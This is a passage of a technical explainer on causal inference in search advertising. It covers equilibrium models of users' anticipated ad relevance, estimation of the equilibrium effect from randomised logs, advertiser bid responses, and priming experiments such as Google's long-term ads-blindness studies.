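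Asking judges to rate the advertiser's site as well would help, but it would undermine the assumption that the relevance a user experiences doesn't depend on ḡ. Only people who click find out that an ad was misleading, and people with high expectations click more.

The average relevance of the ads a user sees also depends on how pages without ads are counted. Suppose six pages in ten carry an ad scoring 0.8 and the other four carry one scoring 0.3, for an average of 0.6. A stricter relevance threshold removes the four weak ads and leaves those pages empty. The average then rises to 0.8 if it covers only pages with ads, but falls to 0.48 if empty pages count as zero. This choice determines whether the model predicts that a stricter threshold will make users more or less willing to click. Leaving out empty pages seems more sensible, because a user learns little about ads from a page that has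 none. But the same reasoning applies to ads the user never looked at, and a human judge's score cannot be used to identify those.

### A memory that fades

Bottou and colleagues treat ḡ as an average of the relevance a user has experienced, without fixing how much weight last week's ads should get compared with last year's. One simple rule is an *exponentially weighted* average. After the user sees page t, their expectation becomes

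ḡ_{t+1} = (1 − λ) ḡ_t + λ g_t

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The user moves a fraction λ of the way from their old expectation towards the relevance of the page they have just seen. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the latest page has weight λ, the one before it λ(1 − λ), the one before that λ(1 − λ)², and so on. Older pages never drop out completely, but their weights shrink towards zero.

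If λ = 0.02 and the publisher loosens its threshold so that average relevance falls from 0.6 to 0.5, the gap between expected and actual relevance shrinks by 2% with each page. It halves after about 34 pages, and after 100 pages the user expects about 0.513. Halving the gap takes 11 or 12 days for someone who sees three pages with ads a day, and about eight months for someone who sees one a week. Heavy searchers count for more in the click yield, so it would approach its long-run level well before most people's expectations did.

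If relevance stays constant, the expectation stops changing only when it equals that relevance, whatever the value of λ. The same is true of any average whose weights sum to one and gradually shift to newer pages. This also helps explain why Bottou and colleagues could leave the details open, since an equilibrium analysis depends on where expectations end up, and λ only affects how fast they get there.

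Relevance varies from page to page, so ḡ keeps moving a little even at equilibrium. If the variation is independent across pages, the standard deviation of ḡ over time is √(λ/(2 − λ)) times that of g. This factor is about a tenth for λ = 0.02 and a third for λ = 0.2. A user with a long memory therefore has a nearly constant expectation, which a model can reasonably treat as fixed. But that expectation also takes longer to reach equilibrium after a change.

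The rule fits badly with the story about the spam site. With λ = 0.02, one ad with a relevance of zero lowers an expectation of 0.6 only to 0.588, which is unlikely to make anyone skip a hotel ad a week later. If a single bad experience does have that effect, either λ must be larger or people must give extra weight to disappointments.

Weighting disappointments more heavily would also change the equilibrium. Suppose half the pages score 0.8 and half score 0.4, and the user learns at a rate of 0.02 from pages that exceed their expectation and 0.04 from pages that fall short. Their expectation then settles around 0.53, although the average relevance is 0.6. The publisher could raise the expectation to 0.6 by making every page score 0.6, which would leave average relevance unchanged. A model that treats memory as a plain average would not capture this effect, and would undervalue any change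 that mainly removes the worst ads.

### Parameter or variable

In the memory rule, ḡ is a variable, and an equation computes its value on each page from earlier values. In the preprint's model, ḡ is a parameter, a fixed number in the click function, much as θ is a fixed number in the scoring function. Unlike θ, which the publisher sets, ḡ comes from the user's history.

Anticipated relevance is treated as a parameter because causal graphs must be *acyclic*, meaning they have no loops. Without loops, anyone who knows the functions and the exogenous variables can compute all the other variables in time order, and can do so again after an intervention. The condition ḡ_k = G_k(θ, ḡ_k) violates this requirement because it makes ḡ_k one of its own causes.

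One solution is to unroll the loop over time, as the memory rule does, but this requires modeling a lot of history. Bottou and colleagues thought it relatively easy to model all the auctions in one user's thirty-minute session together, but challenging to do the same for several weeks, which is how long user reactions take to build up. Linking pages also leaves fewer independent trials to learn from, and a model that linked everything would have only one.

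The alternative is to keep the graph for a single page and replace the user's history with a parameter, ḡ, the value at which their expectation settles. In this model, past ads affect the user's clicks only through this expectation, so once every ḡ_k is fixed, the publisher can again treat millions of pages as separate trials.

Other researchers have interpreted equations with loops in a similar way. According to *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013), such equations can be rules for calculating the next moment's values from the current ones, repeated until the values stop changing, or they can describe the equilibrium of a system that changes continuously. The memory rule and its resting value are an example of the first interpretation.

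It isn't always safe to reason about causes from a system at equilibrium. In a footnote to the published paper, Bottou and colleagues cite two works on equilibrium data. The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and Thomas Richardson interpreted chain graphs as the equilibrium states of feedback processes. Dash (2003), in the doctoral thesis *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, asked when it makes no difference whether a variable is fixed by hand before or after the system settles.

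A hypothetical ad system shows how the order can matter. The publisher runs a controller that raises the mainline reserve when pages average more than 1.5 mainline ads and lowers it when they average fewer. Once the system settles, the average is 1.5 whether advertisers' demand is strong and the reserve high, or demand is weak and the reserve low. From these data alone, an analyst might conclude that the reserve has no effect on the number of ads. But if the publisher switched off the controller and doubled the reserve, many ads would disappear.

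The fading memory doesn't have this problem if a user's expectations don't affect which ads they see. The result is G_k at the new setting whether the publisher changes θ and lets expectations settle, or an analyst solves for the resting value first and then changes θ in the solution.

If expectations affect which ads a user sees, the resting value may not exist or may not be unique. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters et al., 2016) develops a general theory of models with loops. Unlike an acyclic model, which always has exactly one solution, a cyclic model may have none or several, and an intervention can leave a model that had a unique solution without one. The final version of this work, *Foundations of structural causal models with cycles and latent variables* (Bongers, Forré et al., 2021), reports that many other convenient properties of acyclic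 models also fail for cyclic models.

Suppose, for example, that a search engine learns people's tastes from their clicks. Users who expect a relevance above 0.5 click often, so the search engine learns what they like and shows them ads with a relevance of 0.7. Users who expect lower relevance rarely click, and they get ads with a relevance of 0.3. Both 0.7 and 0.3 satisfy the equilibrium condition, and which one a user reaches depends on the relevance they expected at first. A user who expects little because they came from a worse search engine could stay at 0.3 permanently.

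Now suppose the publisher raises ad relevance to 0.7 for people who rarely click, and lowers it to 0.3 for frequent clickers by crowding their pages with weak ads. Anyone who expects more than 0.5 then finds the ads less relevant than expected, and everyone else finds them more relevant. No value of ḡ satisfies the condition any longer, and expectations fluctuate around 0.5 without settling.

The assumption that expectations don't affect ad relevance rules out both situations, since each θ then gives exactly one G_k(θ). It also justifies leaving out the history. Bongers and colleagues showed that if part of a model has a unique output for every possible input, one can remove its internal variables without changing the causal or counterfactual conclusions about the rest. Here the input is the scoring parameter and the output is the user's settled expectation.

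That result covers only the system at equilibrium, so the summary still omits all information about timing. Two settings with the same equilibrium look equally good, even if one gives the publisher months of lower clicks before reaching it. A single visit to a spam site does not change ḡ, because its equilibrium value depends only on what the system delivers on average. A model that tracked each user's state over time would keep this information but would need many more assumptions about how that state changes.

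The summary also depends on the ad system staying the same long enough for users' expectations to adjust. With the memory described above, someone who sees ads once a week would be only halfway to a new expectation after eight months, and the publisher would probably have changed the system again by then.

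## How a small change to the scoring system shifts the equilibrium

A publisher that never leaves its system alone for eight months can still ask how much the click yield would have differed at equilibrium if it had set θ slightly differently, long enough before the logs began for every user's expectations to settle. Bottou and colleagues answer this with *quasi-static analysis*, a method from physics. A physicist can treat a gas as being in equilibrium while a piston compresses it, provided the piston moves slowly enough. Similarly, they assume that the publisher changes θ so slowly that expectations always keep up, so the condition ḡ_k = G_k(θ, ḡ_k) holds at every moment.

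### From one user to the whole system

If a user's anticipated relevance equals the relevance delivered both before and after the change, the two must have changed by the same amount:

dḡ_k = dG_k = (∂G_k/∂θ) dθ + (∂G_k/∂ḡ_k) dḡ_k

The term with dθ is the change in relevance caused by the new setting. The term with dḡ_k is any further change that happens because the user now expects something different. The model assumes that expectations don't affect which ads a user sees, so this further change is zero, leaving

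dḡ_k = (∂G_k/∂θ) dθ

Click yield depends on θ and on every user's expectation, so its total change is

dY = (∂Y/∂θ) dθ + Σ (∂Y/∂ḡ_k) dḡ_k

User k's expectation affects only user k's pages, which are a share p_k of all pages. That makes ∂Y/∂ḡ_k equal to p_k times ∂Y_k/∂ḡ_k. Substituting this and the expression for dḡ_k gives

dY = [∂Y/∂θ + Σ p_k (∂Y_k/∂ḡ_k)(∂G_k/∂θ)] dθ

The sum has a term for each of millions of users, and no publisher could measure how every one of them responds. This is where the model needs its other assumption, that all users respond alike. If ∂Y_k/∂ḡ_k is the same number for everyone, written ∂Y/∂ḡ, it can move outside the sum. What stays inside, Σ p_k ∂G_k/∂θ, is just the change in average relevance, ∂G/∂θ. The result is

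dY = [∂Y/∂θ + (∂Y/∂ḡ)(∂G/∂θ)] dθ

∂Y/∂θ is the direct effect. The product is the users' reaction, which is how much more relevant the ads become times the extra clicks from each unit of expected relevance. Together they make up the *equilibrium effect*, the change in performance once users' expectations match what the new setting delivers. The derivation doesn't require Y to be clicks, so a publisher could use revenue instead.

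### Two derivatives from one log

The publisher can estimate both derivatives with respect to θ from a randomised log. Click yield is the average of y over P^θ(ω), the probability of everything that happens on a page when the setting is θ, so

∂Y/∂θ = ∫ y [∂P^θ(ω)/∂θ] dω

As it stands, this is not an average over logged pages, because the slope of the probability has replaced the probability. But the derivative of a logarithm is the derivative of the function divided by the function, so ∂P^θ/∂θ equals P^θ times ∂log P^θ/∂θ. Putting that in restores the average:

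∂Y/∂θ = ∫ y [∂log P^θ(ω)/∂θ] P^θ(ω) dω ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ w′ᵢ, where w′ᵢ = ∂log P^θ(qᵢ|xᵢ,aᵢ)/∂θ

Taking the logarithm turns the product of nine factors into a sum, and the eight terms that don't contain θ have a derivative of zero. The publisher therefore needs only the factor its own engineers wrote, just as with importance sampling. This is called the *policy gradient* method in reinforcement learning, and Bottou and colleagues trace it to Ronald Williams in 1992.

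In the Bing experiment, the weight w′ for a proportional change in the average reserve is ε/σ, where ε is the page's random draw and σ is 0.3. A page whose draw was one standard deviation above average gets a weight of about 3.3, and one a standard deviation below gets about −3.3. If pages with higher reserves received fewer clicks, the weighted average is negative.

Applying the same weights to relevance ratings instead of clicks gives ∂G/∂θ. This estimate is much less precise than the one for clicks, because clicks are recorded automatically while human judges have to rate relevance. With a click yield of 0.10 and 22 million pages, the standard error on the effect of a 10% change in reserves is about 0.00002 clicks per page. If judges rated 10,000 of those pages and their ratings had a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error on the change in relevance would be about 0.0007.

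That second figure also depends on a precaution. The weights average zero, so subtracting a constant from every rating doesn't change the expected answer, but it can remove a lot of noise. If ratings average 0.6, subtracting 0.6 from each cuts the variance of the estimate to about a tenth. (For clicks, subtracting 0.10 only cuts it by a tenth, since most pages have no clicks anyway.)

These weights also avoid the huge ratios that cause problems in importance sampling. When a proposed setting θ\* is too far from the logged settings for a usable estimate of its click yield, the publisher can still find out whether a small step towards θ\* would have raised or lowered the yield, and how fast. Bottou and colleagues consider this information worse than a reliable estimate at θ\* but better than no answer.

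The Bing experiment could not detect users' reactions because it randomised page by page. The same design helps here, because ∂Y/∂θ is meant to exclude those reactions.

*Experimenting in Equilibrium* (Wager and Xu, 2019) applies the same idea to an experiment on a marketplace that pays freelance suppliers. Raising everyone's pay would attract more suppliers and leave less work for each. So the platform randomly adds a tiny amount to some suppliers' pay and subtracts it from others', and measures how participation responds while total supply barely changes. *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021) formalizes this by requiring that the individual price changes average zero and shrink in size as the sample grows.

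Estimating the remaining derivative, ∂Y/∂ḡ, requires a *priming experiment*, which shows different ads to different groups of users for a time and then shows every group the same ads. The same log can't provide this estimate because the publisher can't randomize a user's expectations before each auction.

### A stricter threshold, in numbers

Suppose the click yield is 0.10 and the publisher is considering a slightly stricter relevance threshold. All the numbers are invented. Removing the weakest ads costs 0.002 clicks per page at once and raises average relevance by 0.05, and ∂Y/∂ḡ is 0.06. Then

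dY = −0.002 + 0.06 × 0.05 = −0.002 + 0.003 = +0.001

The direct estimate is a 2% loss of clicks, but the equilibrium effect is a 1% gain. A publisher that relied only on the direct estimate would reject the change.

The net effect depends heavily on ∂Y/∂ḡ, which is the hardest number to get. It is zero when ∂Y/∂ḡ is 0.04. If a priming experiment put ∂Y/∂ḡ at 0.06 ± 0.03, the net effect could range from −0.0005 to +0.0025, and the publisher wouldn't know whether to make the change, however precise its logs were.

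The gain would also arrive late. For the user with the fading memory described earlier, expected relevance moves 2% of the way toward actual relevance with each page. Their click rate returns to its old level once their expectation has made two thirds of the adjustment, about 54 pages with ads after the change, or 18 days at three pages a day. They make up for the clicks lost in the meantime about 141 pages, or 47 days, after the change. A two-week live test would end while this user was still clicking less than before.

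Other researchers make the same split between a direct effect and a reaction. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021) divides the slope of a prediction model's long-run error into one term for the model itself and one for the shift it causes in its data. In *Policy Learning with Competing Agents*, Sahoo and Wager (2022) studied a college that scores its applicants and can admit only a fixed share. A new scoring rule changes who gets in. It also changes how hard applicants work on their grades and test scores, which moves the cut-off score that later applicants respond to.

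Sahoo and Wager also tested how much the shift in the cut-off matters by simulating a college that admits 30% of its applicants, with eight types of student based on a US survey of 14,915 people. They tuned the scoring rule with and without the term for this shift. Including it raised the college's result from 5.10 to 5.95 when the aim was months of enrolment, from 2.65 to 2.77 when it was academic performance, and from 1.71 to 2.71 when it was admitting poorer students. Both versions allowed for students adapting to the scoring rule, so the gains come only from tracking the cut-off. The simulated students behaved exactly as the model assumed, so these results show the gains only when the model of people's reactions is right.

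### When expectations change the ads

The derivation dropped the term for how a user's expectations affect the ads they see. An ad system that retrains on clicks may well need that term, because users who expect more relevant ads click more, and their clicks affect which ads come next.

The *feedback gain* κ is how much the relevance delivered changes when anticipated relevance rises by one unit, or ∂G/∂ḡ. Keeping it in the equilibrium condition gives

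dḡ = (∂G/∂θ) dθ + κ dḡ, and so dḡ = (∂G/∂θ) dθ / (1 − κ)

With κ = 0.5, the stricter threshold first raises relevance by 0.05. Users come to expect this, and their higher expectations raise relevance by another 0.025, then by 0.0125, and so on. The total approaches 0.10, twice the original improvement. A negative κ would instead cancel part of any improvement. This could happen if the publisher showed more ads, and weaker ones, to people who click readily.

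| Feedback gain κ | Change in anticipated relevance | Clicks added by users' reaction | Net change in click yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.003 | +0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.006 | +0.004 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.030 | +0.028 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.060 | +0.058 |
| 1.5 | −0.10 | −0.006 | −0.008 |

(The table keeps ∂Y/∂ḡ at 0.06 throughout. In practice ∂Y/∂ḡ would have to include any clicks users add because the ads themselves got better, so it would probably vary with κ.)

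Wager and Xu derived a formula of the same form for their marketplace. The effect of higher pay on supply is the response measured in the experiment, divided by one minus a feedback term. The feedback is negative there because extra suppliers take work from each other, so the true effect is smaller than the measured response. They cite an extreme case from research on college tuition subsidies. A small trial doesn't affect graduate wages, but a national subsidy would produce more graduates and reduce their wage advantage. Ignoring this could make the estimate wrong by an order of magnitude.

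Wager and Xu's platform can calculate its feedback term from the way its own system allocates work. For a search engine, κ depends on how users' clicks respond to expectations as well as on how the engine selects ads, so the publisher has to estimate at least part of κ from experiments. When κ is near 0, an error of 0.05 changes the estimated rise in anticipated relevance by about 5%. When κ is near 0.9, the same error puts the rise anywhere between 0.33 and 1.00, and a rise of 1.00 is impossible on a scale that ends at 1. A publisher that finds κ close to 1 can therefore conclude that the system is very sensitive, but can't reliably estimate the size of the effect.

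Expectations also take longer to settle when κ is positive, because the relevance they are approaching moves away as they adjust. Under the fading-memory rule, each page closes a fraction λ(1 − κ) of the remaining gap. With λ = 0.02, closing half the gap takes 34 pages if κ = 0, 69 if κ = 0.5, and 346 if κ = 0.9. At three pages a day, 346 pages take almost four months, so the assumption that the publisher changes θ slowly enough is harder to meet when the feedback matters more.

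When κ is above 1, the formula still locates the new equilibrium correctly, but users will never reach it. For κ = 1.5, it gives a fall of 0.10 in anticipated relevance. However, any small rise in expectations produces a larger rise in relevance, so expectations move further from that equilibrium with every page. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (2026) draws the same distinction for systems of linear equations, which can have a unique solution even when the feedback is too strong for repeated adjustment to converge on it.

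Very negative feedback can also stop a system from settling. In Sahoo and Wager's model, applicants respond only to the previous year's cut-off score, so the cut-off can swing too high one year and too low the next. Their guarantee of convergence requires the slope of this response to be between −1 and 1. Search users who average over many pages overshoot less easily. With λ = 0.02, their expectations would settle for any κ between −99 and 1, so only the upper limit is likely to matter.

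### When users differ

A single average slope can mislead across users, just as it did across shopping and health pages. Suppose that half of all pages go to responsive users with a slope of 0.10, and half go to unresponsive users with a slope of 0.02. The average is still 0.06. Suppose too that the stricter threshold raises relevance by only 0.02 for the responsive users and by 0.08 for the others, perhaps because the responsive users already had good ads. The average gain is still 0.05. But the extra clicks are now

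½ × 0.10 × 0.02 + ½ × 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0018

instead of 0.003. After the direct loss of 0.002, the net effect is −0.0002, so a change that looked worthwhile on average loses clicks.

The general rule comes from the derivation at the point before it assumes that all users respond alike. Write s_k for user k's slope and r_k for the relevance they gain. Then

Σ p_k s_k r_k = (average s) × (average r) + covariance of s and r

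where the averages and the covariance give each user the weight p_k. In the example the covariance is −0.0012. If the responsive users had received the larger gain, it would have been +0.0012, and the net effect would have been +0.0022.

So differences between users matter here only if their slopes and relevance gains vary together. If everyone gains the same 0.05 in relevance, the average slope gives the right answer no matter how much individual slopes vary. The size of the covariance can't exceed the standard deviation of the slopes times the standard deviation of the gains, which are 0.04 and 0.03 in the example. A publisher that knew only these spreads and the two averages could conclude that users' reactions would add between 0.0018 and 0.0042 clicks per page. To be confident of a net gain, it would need the product of the two standard deviations to be below 0.001.

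The publisher can look for such a pattern by dividing users into groups. It can get each group's relevance gain from the log fairly easily. The slopes are harder to get, since every group needs a priming experiment large enough to measure its own response.

Feedback gains can vary too, and averaging them first can give the wrong multiplier. If κ is 0 for half the pages and 0.8 for the other half, feedback multiplies the improvement in relevance by 1 on the first half and by 5 on the second, for an average of 3. Putting the average κ of 0.4 into the formula would give only 1.67. Users with strong feedback may therefore account for most of the long-run effect even if they are a minority.

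### Adding the advertisers

Advertisers react to the threshold as well, and their bids help decide which ads users see. Let b be the average bid in dollars. Suppose that users and advertisers settle according to these equations:

dḡ = 0.05 − 0.5 db

db = −0.04 + 0.5 dḡ

In the equation for users, the stricter threshold still raises relevance by 0.05. But higher bids can carry weak ads over the reserve, so a 10-cent increase in the average bid would lower relevance by 0.05. In the equation for advertisers, the threshold leads them to cut bids by 4 cents, and they raise bids by half a cent for every 0.01 rise in anticipated relevance. The size and even the sign of that last response are guesses.

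Neither change can be worked out alone, because each appears in the other's equation. Substituting the expression for db into the equation for users gives

dḡ = 0.05 − 0.5(−0.04 + 0.5 dḡ) = 0.07 − 0.25 dḡ

so dḡ = 0.07/1.25 = 0.056, and db = −0.04 + 0.5 × 0.056 = −0.012. Relevance rises by slightly more than it would with users alone, because lower bids keep out a few more weak ads. Bids fall by 1.2 cents instead of 4, because advertisers now reach users who are readier to click.

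The change in click yield needs a term for bids:

dY = −0.002 + 0.06 × 0.056 + (∂Y/∂b) × (−0.012) = 0.00136 − 0.012 × (∂Y/∂b)

∂Y/∂b is the number of clicks per page that an extra dollar on the average bid would add by getting more ads onto the page. If it is 0.02, the net effect is +0.00112. If it is 0.2, the net effect is −0.00104, so the stricter threshold loses clicks in the long run. The net effect changes sign when ∂Y/∂b is about 0.113.

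We underestimate the gain if we estimate the users' reaction with bids fixed, estimate the advertisers' reaction with expectations fixed, and add the two. That gives dḡ = 0.05 and db = −0.04. With ∂Y/∂b at 0.02, the predicted gain is 0.0002, less than a fifth of the correct value.

Bids adjust far sooner than users' expectations, so early measurements would reflect the full 4-cent fall in bids but no change in expectations. At that point, the click yield is down by 0.0028 if ∂Y/∂b is 0.02, and by 0.010 if it is 0.2. The larger drop is 10%, and nearly all of it would reverse as users adjusted and bids recovered.

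### What a click is worth to an advertiser

To predict how advertisers will adjust their bids, Bottou and colleagues first infer what a click is worth to each of them. Let V_a be that value for advertiser a, Y_a the number of clicks it gets, and Z_a the total it pays. A rational advertiser chooses its bid b_a to make V_a Y_a − Z_a as large as possible. At the best bid, bidding slightly more would add exactly as much cost as value, so

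V_a = (∂Z_a/∂b_a) / (∂Y_a/∂b_a)

The value of a click is the marginal cost divided by the marginal clicks. (The July 2013 preprint by Bottou and colleagues prints this ratio upside down, which would give clicks per dollar. Bottou's tutorial slides have it the right way up.)

For example, suppose an advertiser bids $2.00 and gets 100 clicks a day for $150. A bid of $2.10 would get it 110 clicks for $175, so the extra ten clicks would cost $2.50 each. If the advertiser has chosen not to bid more, a click must be worth about $2.50 to it, which is more than its bid and well above the $1.50 it pays on average.

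The publisher can't randomise an advertiser's bid, but it ranks ads by bid times score, so multiplying the score by a random number affects placement in the same way as multiplying the bid by that number. The publisher can then recalculate the prices that the altered bid would have produced and estimate both derivatives from the log.

Once the publisher knows every V_a, it holds those values fixed and works out how the best bids would change with θ. Differentiating each advertiser's condition gives one linear equation per advertiser, with every rival's bid change as an unknown, and the publisher solves these equations together. To include users, it adds their equilibrium equations to the same system. The method is the same as in the two-line example, but the coefficients are harder to estimate. They are second derivatives, such as how the extra clicks from a higher bid would change if a rival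 also bid more, and many pairs of advertisers rarely meet in an auction.

Some advertisers don't fit the method. If an ad appears only a few times, the publisher can't estimate how its clicks and payments change with the bid, although pooling similar advertisers may help. Other advertisers bid very high to win every auction, counting on the second-price rule to keep their costs reasonable. A slightly different bid would change neither their clicks nor their payments, so the ratio of the two changes is zero divided by zero. The publisher can cap their bids, but it learns only a lower bound on what a click is worth to them. The calculation also leaves out companies that don't advertise yet and might start if the ads around them improved.

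Bottou and colleagues also warn against trusting the solution when the system of equations is close to having no unique answer, which is the many-advertiser version of κ near 1. This can happen when some advertisers can't find a bid that gives them a satisfactory return. Rationality doesn't determine what they do next, and they might leave, rewrite the ad, or keep losing money for a while.

Combining the advertisers with the users is difficult because the method holds V_a fixed, and V_a is the value of a click from the people who were clicking before. That value may fall if users come to trust ads more, since some of the new clicks may come from people who are only mildly interested and seldom buy. It may rise if a stricter threshold leaves mostly serious shoppers. Either change would affect the bids in ways that can't be inferred from the old auction data, and Bottou and colleagues report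 no experiment that solves for users and advertisers together.

### Larger changes

All these results describe the slope at the current setting, and the slope can change quickly. The first ads to go under a stricter threshold are the worst ones, which few people wanted. Tightening it further removes ads that users would have clicked and been happy with. Suppose that after t steps like the one in the example, the true long-run change in click yield is

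0.001t − 0.0001t²

The derivative correctly shows that the publisher should start tightening. But it predicts gains of 0.005 after five steps and 0.010 after ten, when the true gains are 0.0025 and zero. The publisher should stop after five steps, which can't be determined from the original estimate.

The publisher can estimate the direct effect's part of this curvature from the log, because the method used for ∂Y/∂θ extends to second derivatives. But measuring the curvature of the response to anticipated relevance would require priming experiments at several levels of ad quality.

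Another approach is to take a small step, estimate the slope again and repeat. Wager and Xu did this in a simulated marketplace, where the payment started at 30 and quickly settled near the best value of about 17. Their suppliers reached a new equilibrium every day, but search users need weeks or months to do so. Sahoo and Wager ran their simulation for 50 steps, each beginning only after the cut-off score had settled. If each step took a search engine two months, 50 steps would take more than eight years.

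Small steps also can't reveal other equilibria. *Fixed-Population Causal Inference for Models of Equilibrium* (2025) notes that estimates of this kind capture only local changes around the equilibrium that held during the experiment. In the earlier example of a search engine that learns people's tastes, users who start out expecting a relevance above 0.5 settle at 0.7, and the rest settle at 0.3. If the publisher measured κ among users settled at 0.3, it would find exactly zero, because slightly higher expectations would still be below 0.5 and the ads would stay the same.

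If the publisher showed these users ads with a relevance of 0.7 for about 35 pages, their expectations would pass 0.5 at the learning rate used above. The publisher could then return to the old system, and the users would keep getting ads with a relevance of 0.7. With κ at zero, the formula wrongly implies that such a temporary improvement would have no lasting effect.

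## Measuring how past ads change present clicks

The equilibrium effect combines three derivatives, two of which can be estimated from a randomised log. The third is ∂Y/∂ḡ, the number of extra clicks per page when users expect ads to be one unit more relevant. Bing's system could draw a new random reserve just before each auction, but it could not randomise users' expectations this way, because users arrive with expectations they have formed over weeks.

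Using ordinary logs to compare clicks between people who have seen good ads and people who have seen bad ones would repeat the mistake in the Simpson's paradox table. Someone who shops online a lot may see more relevant ads because many advertisers want to appear on shopping searches, and may also click more because they want to buy something. To separate the effect of expectations from that of intentions, the publisher has to randomise people instead of pages, and then give their expectations time to change.

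### Why a longer test is not enough

The simplest way to do this is to split users into two fixed groups and give one the new system. In the earlier invented example, the stricter threshold immediately lowers clicks by 0.002 per page and eventually raises them by 0.003 through users' higher expectations, so its true long-run effect is +0.001. Expectations close 2% of the remaining gap with each page. The publisher runs the test until every user has seen 70 pages with ads, which takes a little over three weeks at three pages a day.

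On the first page, users haven't adjusted at all, and by the 70th they have made about 75% of the adjustment. The average over the test is

1 − (1 − 0.98⁷⁰) / (70 × 0.02) ≈ 0.46

With only 46% of the eventual adjustment present, the measured effect is

−0.002 + 0.46 × 0.003 ≈ −0.0006

The publisher sees a loss and rejects a change that would have increased clicks. Adding more users would make the publisher more confident in an estimate that has the wrong sign.

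An analyst could look at the trend instead. The effect averages −0.0012 over the first 35 pages and −0.0001 over the last 35, so it is clearly improving. But even with no noise, the long-run effect estimated from these two averages depends on how fast the analyst thinks users learn. An analyst who knows that users close 2% of the gap per page recovers the correct +0.001. Assuming 1% gives +0.0025, and assuming 4% gives +0.0003.

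Sometimes the early result is also the opposite of the long-term one for reasons unrelated to ads. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, gives the example of a search engine that makes its results worse. People have to search more often to find what they want, so the engine's share of queries rises at first, but later they abandon it.

### Priming users, then treating them alike

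Bottou and colleagues proposed a two-phase experiment. In the *priming phase*, randomly selected users get ads from a slightly degraded version of the system while everyone else gets the normal one. In the second phase, all users get the normal system. The primed users still expect weaker ads, so they should click less than the others on equally good pages.

Call the two groups' expectations in the second phase ḡ_P (primed) and ḡ_C (control), and their click yields Y_P and Y_C. Since both groups now have the same scoring parameter θ, the direct effect of the degraded system drops out of the comparison. For a small difference in expectations, what is left is

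Y_P − Y_C ≈ (∂Y/∂ḡ)(ḡ_P − ḡ_C)

and so

∂Y/∂ḡ ≈ (Y_P − Y_C) / (ḡ_P − ḡ_C)

The effect of remembered relevance on clicks is the difference in clicks divided by the difference in remembered relevance. The publisher can count the clicks, but it has to infer the remembered relevance from the ads it showed and an assumption about how users' memory works.

Suppose the degraded system lowers average relevance from 0.6 to 0.5, and each primed user sees 100 pages of it. As in the earlier fading-memory example, their expectation falls to about 0.513, 0.087 below the control group's. Over the 35 pages each user sees in the second phase, this gap shrinks by 2% per page and averages 0.063. If the true slope is 0.06, the primed group gets about 0.0038 fewer clicks per page, and dividing that difference by the average gap gives back 0.06.

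Detecting an effect of 0.0038 clicks against a click yield of 0.10 requires many users. To estimate the slope to within about ±0.01, the publisher needs roughly 52,000 users in each group if everyone has the same underlying click rate, or about 100,000 if click rates vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.05. Halving the degradation would annoy users less, but it would also halve the signal and quadruple the number of users required.

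Degrading the ads also measures how users respond to worse ads, while the publisher in the example wants to know how they respond to better ones. The two responses could differ if people learn faster from disappointments than from pleasant surprises. The publisher could check by priming another group with better ads, for instance by showing it only the best-scoring ones.

### What can bias the ratio

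The easiest mistake is to divide by 0.1, the amount by which the degraded system was worse. This gives a slope of 0.038, but it ignores both the incomplete learning in the priming phase and the recovery in the second phase. The error matters for the decision because the stricter threshold breaks even at a slope of 0.04. A shorter second phase would leave less time for recovery but give the publisher fewer pages to count clicks on.

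The correct gap depends on how long users remember, which the publisher doesn't know beforehand. Here is what an analyst would conclude from the same difference of 0.0038 clicks under different assumptions:

| Assumed share of the gap closed per page | Average gap in expectations, second phase | Inferred slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.036 | 0.104 |
| 1% | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 2% (true) | 0.063 | 0.060 |
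| 4% | 0.053 | 0.071 |
| 20% | 0.014 | 0.264 |

Misjudging the rate by a factor of two in either direction matters little, because users with long memories learn less during priming but also forget less afterwards, and these errors partly cancel. Larger errors are serious, but as Bottou and colleagues pointed out, the experiment also shows how long users take to recover. If the difference in clicks halves after about 34 pages, the rate is near 2%, and if it halves after three pages, the rate is near 20%. Even a rough recovery curve would rule out the last row.

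Another problem is that the publisher randomises identifiers, which may not correspond to people. The usual identifier is a *cookie*, a small file that a website stores in the browser to recognise it on later visits. Someone who deletes their cookies comes back as a new user and may land in the other group, still remembering the ads they saw before. If 30% of the cookies in the second phase belong to people who deleted their earlier ones, and the groups are of equal size, those cookies contribute nothing to the difference between the groups, so a slope of 0.06 is measured as 0.042.

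The standard remedy is to analyse only cookies that existed before the experiment began. This makes the sample less representative, since people who never clear their cookies may be unusual in other ways. It also doesn't help with people who use several devices. Someone who splits their searches evenly between a phone in the primed group and a laptop in the control group brings the same mixed experience to both. If every user split their searches evenly between two devices, and each device were assigned independently, the measured slope would be half the true one.

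Users may also leave because of the priming. Suppose half of all users click often, with a click yield of 0.14, and the other half have a yield of 0.06. If the degraded ads drive away 5% of the frequent clickers, the primed group's click yield falls by about 0.001 even if nobody's willingness to click has changed, and this raises the estimated slope from 0.06 to about 0.076. If 5% of the occasional clickers leave instead, the estimated slope falls to about 0.044. The publisher can avoid comparing different mixes of people by counting everyone it originally assigned, with zero clicks for those who never came back, but then the result combines lost clicks with lost visits.

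### How Google measured it

Google had been running similar experiments on its own search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang summarised the work in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) and presented it in full in their conference paper *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015). They wanted to measure *ads blindness* and *ads sightedness*, which are learned decreases and increases in a user's inclination to look at and click ads.

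They started from the ordinary A/B test, in which one group of cookies gets the current system A and another gets a changed system B. They kept each cookie in its group for months so that users had time to learn. But the learning effects were often much smaller than the immediate effect of B, which also varied with the season or other updates to the ad system. Even a small variation could hide the learning. They tried to correct for this with statistical models and found it "basically impossible".

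Their solution was to add a *post-period* after the A/B test, in which the researchers gave both groups system A and compared their clicks. Engineers normally run this kind of test, called an *A/A test*, to check that their randomisation works and that two groups treated identically behave identically. Here, the researchers were looking for a difference. An A/A test before the experiment had confirmed that the groups started out alike, so only their different histories could explain a difference in the post-period.

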